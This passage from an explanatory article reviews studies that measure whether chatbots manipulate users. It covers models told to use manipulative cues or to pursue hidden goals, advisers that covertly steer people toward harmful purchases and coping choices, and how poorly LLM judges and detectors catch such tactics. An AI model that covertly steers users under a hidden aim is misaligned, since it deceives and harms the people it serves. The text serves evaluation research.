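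The researchers then asked experts to label a small number of the harder replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was .15 between the experts and the judge, and −.05 between the experts and ordinary raters. The judge agreed with the experts more than ordinary raters did, but both figures are close to chance. A more capable model can't match human labels on replies that people label differently.

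Raters do agree about broader labels. Two raters in Muir and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly when they sorted utterances into seven strategies. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between broad labels that raters can apply consistently and narrow ones that correspond to a measured effect.

### Two requests, seven messages apart

Suppose a road safety campaign uses a chatbot to talk to a cyclist called Sam. In its second message, the chatbot asks, "Can we add your first name to the list of people who want a crossing on Mill Road?" Sam agrees, and they talk about punctures and bike lights. In its ninth message, the chatbot asks, "Could you hand out leaflets for two hours on Saturday?"

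Each message is an ordinary request, so a judge that read only one would have nothing to label. Together they are foot-in-the-door, but only because Sam agreed to the first. If the chatbot had started with the leaflets, been refused and then asked for Sam's name, the same two messages would have been door-in-the-face. If it had mentioned that the shift starts at six in the morning only after Sam agreed to the leaflets, it would have used a low-ball. The label depends on the order of the requests and on Sam's answers.

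Researchers sometimes use the name of a multi-step tactic for a single message. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in its list of manipulative tactics, illustrates foot-in-the-door with a remark that the full programme is a big commitment, followed by the offer of a free trial. At that point nobody has granted a small request, as foot-in-the-door requires, or refused a large one, as door-in-the-face requires, so neither tactic's effect sizes would apply.

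An LLM judge could avoid this by first listing every request in a conversation, with its size, its position and the answer it got. Code could then check the list for each sequence. The judge would still have to decide which of two requests is larger, but people usually find that easier than deciding whether a sentence appeals to guilt.

### More cues, but seldom more influence

Even reliable labels would be of limited use if they didn't predict what people do. The DeepMind study is the largest test of whether they do. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, covering the policy conversations described earlier and versions about money and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

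In the finance version, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then stake a bonus on their choice, believing the bonus might double or halve. In the health version, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. Both versions also offered a talk with a professional adviser.

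As in the policy version, participants were split about equally among a model told to use manipulative cues, a model given only the hidden goal, and the slanted cards. The researchers counted people as changing sides if they initially opposed the model's position and crossed the midpoint of the scale. A view "grew stronger" if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward that position moved at least half of the remaining distance. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, and bold marks significant differences between the two AI groups.

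| Outcome | Told to use cues | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: view grew stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: gave money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: view grew stronger | **49%** | **42%** | 17% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
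| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | **55%** | **41%** | 46% |
| Health: view grew stronger | **59%** | **50%** | 58% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The two AI groups differed on only three of the 12 outcomes. The policy rows matter most, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. In those conversations, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

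A small effect is still possible. Petition signing was 1.6 percentage points higher when the model was instructed to use cues, and the data are consistent with a true difference of about two points lower to five points higher. Five points is roughly what "but you are free to refuse" adds in the more trustworthy experiments on that phrase. Even when the model was instructed to use cues, about 70% of replies contained none, so the cues probably had little chance to work in many conversations.

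In the health conversations, 55% of people changed sides when the model had the instructions, compared with 41% when it didn't. Cues may explain the difference, but the instructions may also have helped by making the model livelier. Participants rated the model without the instructions as less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5, against 3.3) and less helpful (2.7 against 3.2). The researchers suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to its script in both groups, which made the conversations duller. Nobody counted the cues in these conversations to check whether they made the difference.

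Comparisons between the three topics depend partly on how persuasive the cards were. In the finance version, the odds of a view growing stronger were 4.8 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards, while in the health version they were about equal. Yet a larger share of people held their view more strongly after talking to the model about health (59%) than about finance (49%). The health cards were much more persuasive than the finance cards, perhaps because they appeared to be reviews from a focus group.

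Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, their views were less likely to grow stronger, but they were more likely to sign, pay or ask for an adviser. An evaluator's conclusion about whether the model had more or less influence in India would therefore have depended on whether they measured beliefs or actions.

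### Why fear and guilt may only look ineffective

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed more in conversations that contained particular cues. Some cues correlated with more change, but appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less. Eight cues and four outcomes give 32 possible correlations, one or two of which would be significant by chance alone, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many.

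Even a solid correlation would not show that guilt backfires, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to hear appeals to guilt. The model chose when to use them, and it may do so when someone resists. Suppose that guilt has no effect. Of 200 people, 100 are open to the model's view, and 60% of them adopt it. The other 100 are resistant, and 20% of them adopt it. The model tries guilt on 20 of the open people and on 80 of the resistant ones, because they keep objecting. Only 28% of the people who heard an appeal to guilt would then adopt the view, compared with 52% of those who didn't.

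| | Heard an appeal to guilt | Heard none |
|---|---|---|
| Open people who came round | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Resistant people who came round | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Everyone who came round | 28 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

Appeals to guilt appear to cut the success rate almost in half, although they had no effect. Even if they had raised everyone's chance of being persuaded by ten percentage points, the rate among those who heard them would have been 38%, still well below 52%. Conversely, if a model makes promises only to people who are nearly convinced, promises will look more effective than they are.

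The researchers assigned the two sets of instructions at random, so comparing them avoids this problem, but the comparison can't show whether one cue helped while another did harm.

### A hidden aim with and without tactics

A smaller experiment compared AI advisers with and without a list of tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers. The first tried to help. The second secretly aimed to steer people towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of hidden aim and was also given a set of established psychological tactics.

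Each participant faced three imaginary decisions, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after the conversation. This was the experiment mentioned earlier in which over three quarters of people still called the manipulative advisers helpful.

| Adviser | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
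|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different purchase figures (35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the one that had only a hidden aim), but there too the hidden aim greatly increased purchases and adding the tactics barely changed them.

This is good evidence that developers can't assume a chatbot is safe just because nobody told it to use psychological tactics, but weaker evidence that tactics don't matter. The adviser without a list could still flatter or rush people on its own, and the adviser with a list mostly used gentle tactics. In the emotional conversations, 45.8% of its replies tried to make the user feel good and only 5.1% tried guilt. In the financial ones, 3% used urgency. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about guilt or false deadlines.

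The groups were also small, with about 39 people for each adviser and type of decision. For purchases, the data are consistent with the tactics having a true effect of more than ten points in either direction, which is as large as the effects psychologists usually find for a single tactic.

The results for participants' ratings are less clear than those for their choices. Compared with the neutral adviser, the adviser with tactics shifted ratings of purchases more than the adviser with only the aim did, but it shifted ratings of ways of coping less. When the researchers asked for comments on the purchase conversations, 28.9% of people who had talked to the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the aim. The tactics may have lost some of their effect on people who noticed them.

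### Detectors and the size of a change in belief

Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether labels predict influence. They ran existing manipulation detectors on real conversations and compared the scores with how much people's beliefs changed. The 1,035 participants, recruited in the US and UK, each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds.

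In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive. The incentive was either harmful, such as making a lonely user dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial, such as encouraging that user's independence. The researchers also varied whether the model knew the person's background and values. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the investing question, the statement was that putting more money into investments, even high-risk ones, is generally beneficial.

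Beliefs rose by only 3.3 points on average, but individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22. Shen and colleagues do not report the average change for each kind of incentive, so we can't tell from the study whether harmful aims moved people more than prosocial ones.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects. Some are designed to detect lies, some unethical strategies and some manipulative language.

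| What GPT-4o scored | Correlation with the size of the change in belief |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | .14 |
| Manipulation (prompt for courtroom dialogue) | .04 |
| Truthfulness | .00 |
| Manipulation (prompt for film dialogue) | −.02 |

Only the persuasiveness rating, which doesn't name a tactic, had a significant correlation, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation in how far people moved. The researchers point out that the projects behind these prompts designed them to detect a kind of language, which a prompt can do well without predicting how people react.

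The researchers also asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. These predictions did better, with correlations of .38 to .46 between predicted and actual change. Adding the person's age, personality and values made little consistent difference.

This comparison makes the predictions look somewhat better than they are, because the models knew where each person had started and could read their replies. Someone who begins at 95 can't rise by ten points, and a user who writes "I hadn't thought of that" reveals that they were influenced. Even with this information, GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone.

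### How poor labels hide real effects

Unreliable labels could explain some of these weak results. If a judge often misses a tactic or sees it where it isn't, the conversations it labels will be a mixture of those with the tactic and those without, and the difference between them will shrink. When the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the outcome, the arithmetic is simple:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the labels and the real use of the tactic

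Suppose a tactic has a true correlation of .20 with people's behaviour, about the average for foot-in-the-door or low-ball. If the judge's labels correlate at .5 with the real use of the tactic, an evaluator will see a correlation of only .10. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the evaluator will need four times as many conversations, about 785 instead of 196.

Shen and colleagues report correlations from 1,035 conversations, which gives a margin of error of about .06. Their results for the two manipulation prompts therefore rule out a correlation much above .10 between the labels and influence. If the labels are as poor as those in the example, though, the correlation between the behaviour itself and influence could still be close to .20. The study is strong evidence against using these detectors to estimate influence, but it doesn't settle whether the behaviour they are meant to detect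 has an effect.

Poor labels can't explain all of the results, though. In the DeepMind policy conversations, the researchers changed the model's instructions directly and compared randomly assigned groups, so the comparison didn't depend on how well the judge labelled replies. It still showed no clear gain from adding cues.

### Why simulated users give different answers

Akbulut and colleagues also tested their model on the policy topics with simulated users. These played people who knew either a lot or a little about the subject, and who either resisted the model's suggestions or tended to accept them. The judge found cues in these conversations about twice as often as in conversations with real participants.

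| Instructions to the tested model | Replies with a cue, real people | Replies with a cue, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the user decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave in a conversation. For example, a simulated user told to resist may keep arguing where a paid participant would move on, and each objection can prompt the tested model to try pressure. The researchers could also make the model act more adversarially than they would allow with real participants, because no person would read the replies. This may explain some of the gap.

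The two sets of instructions ranked in the same order with simulated users as with real people. Telling the model to use cues made them about three times as frequent with simulated users and about three and a half times as frequent with real people. A developer could therefore use simulated conversations to compare two versions of a model, or to find replies that deserve a closer look. But it would be a serious mistake to report the 64.5% as the rate that real users would encounter.

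Simulated users are even less suitable for measuring whether people comply. Language models' responses to compliance tactics differ between model families and can even reverse, so they cannot stand in for people's responses. Models also err in different directions when predicting how much people will be persuaded. In the conversations studied by Shen and colleagues, people's beliefs rose by 3.3 points on average, but GPT-4o predicted a rise of 2.0 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1, almost twice the actual rise.
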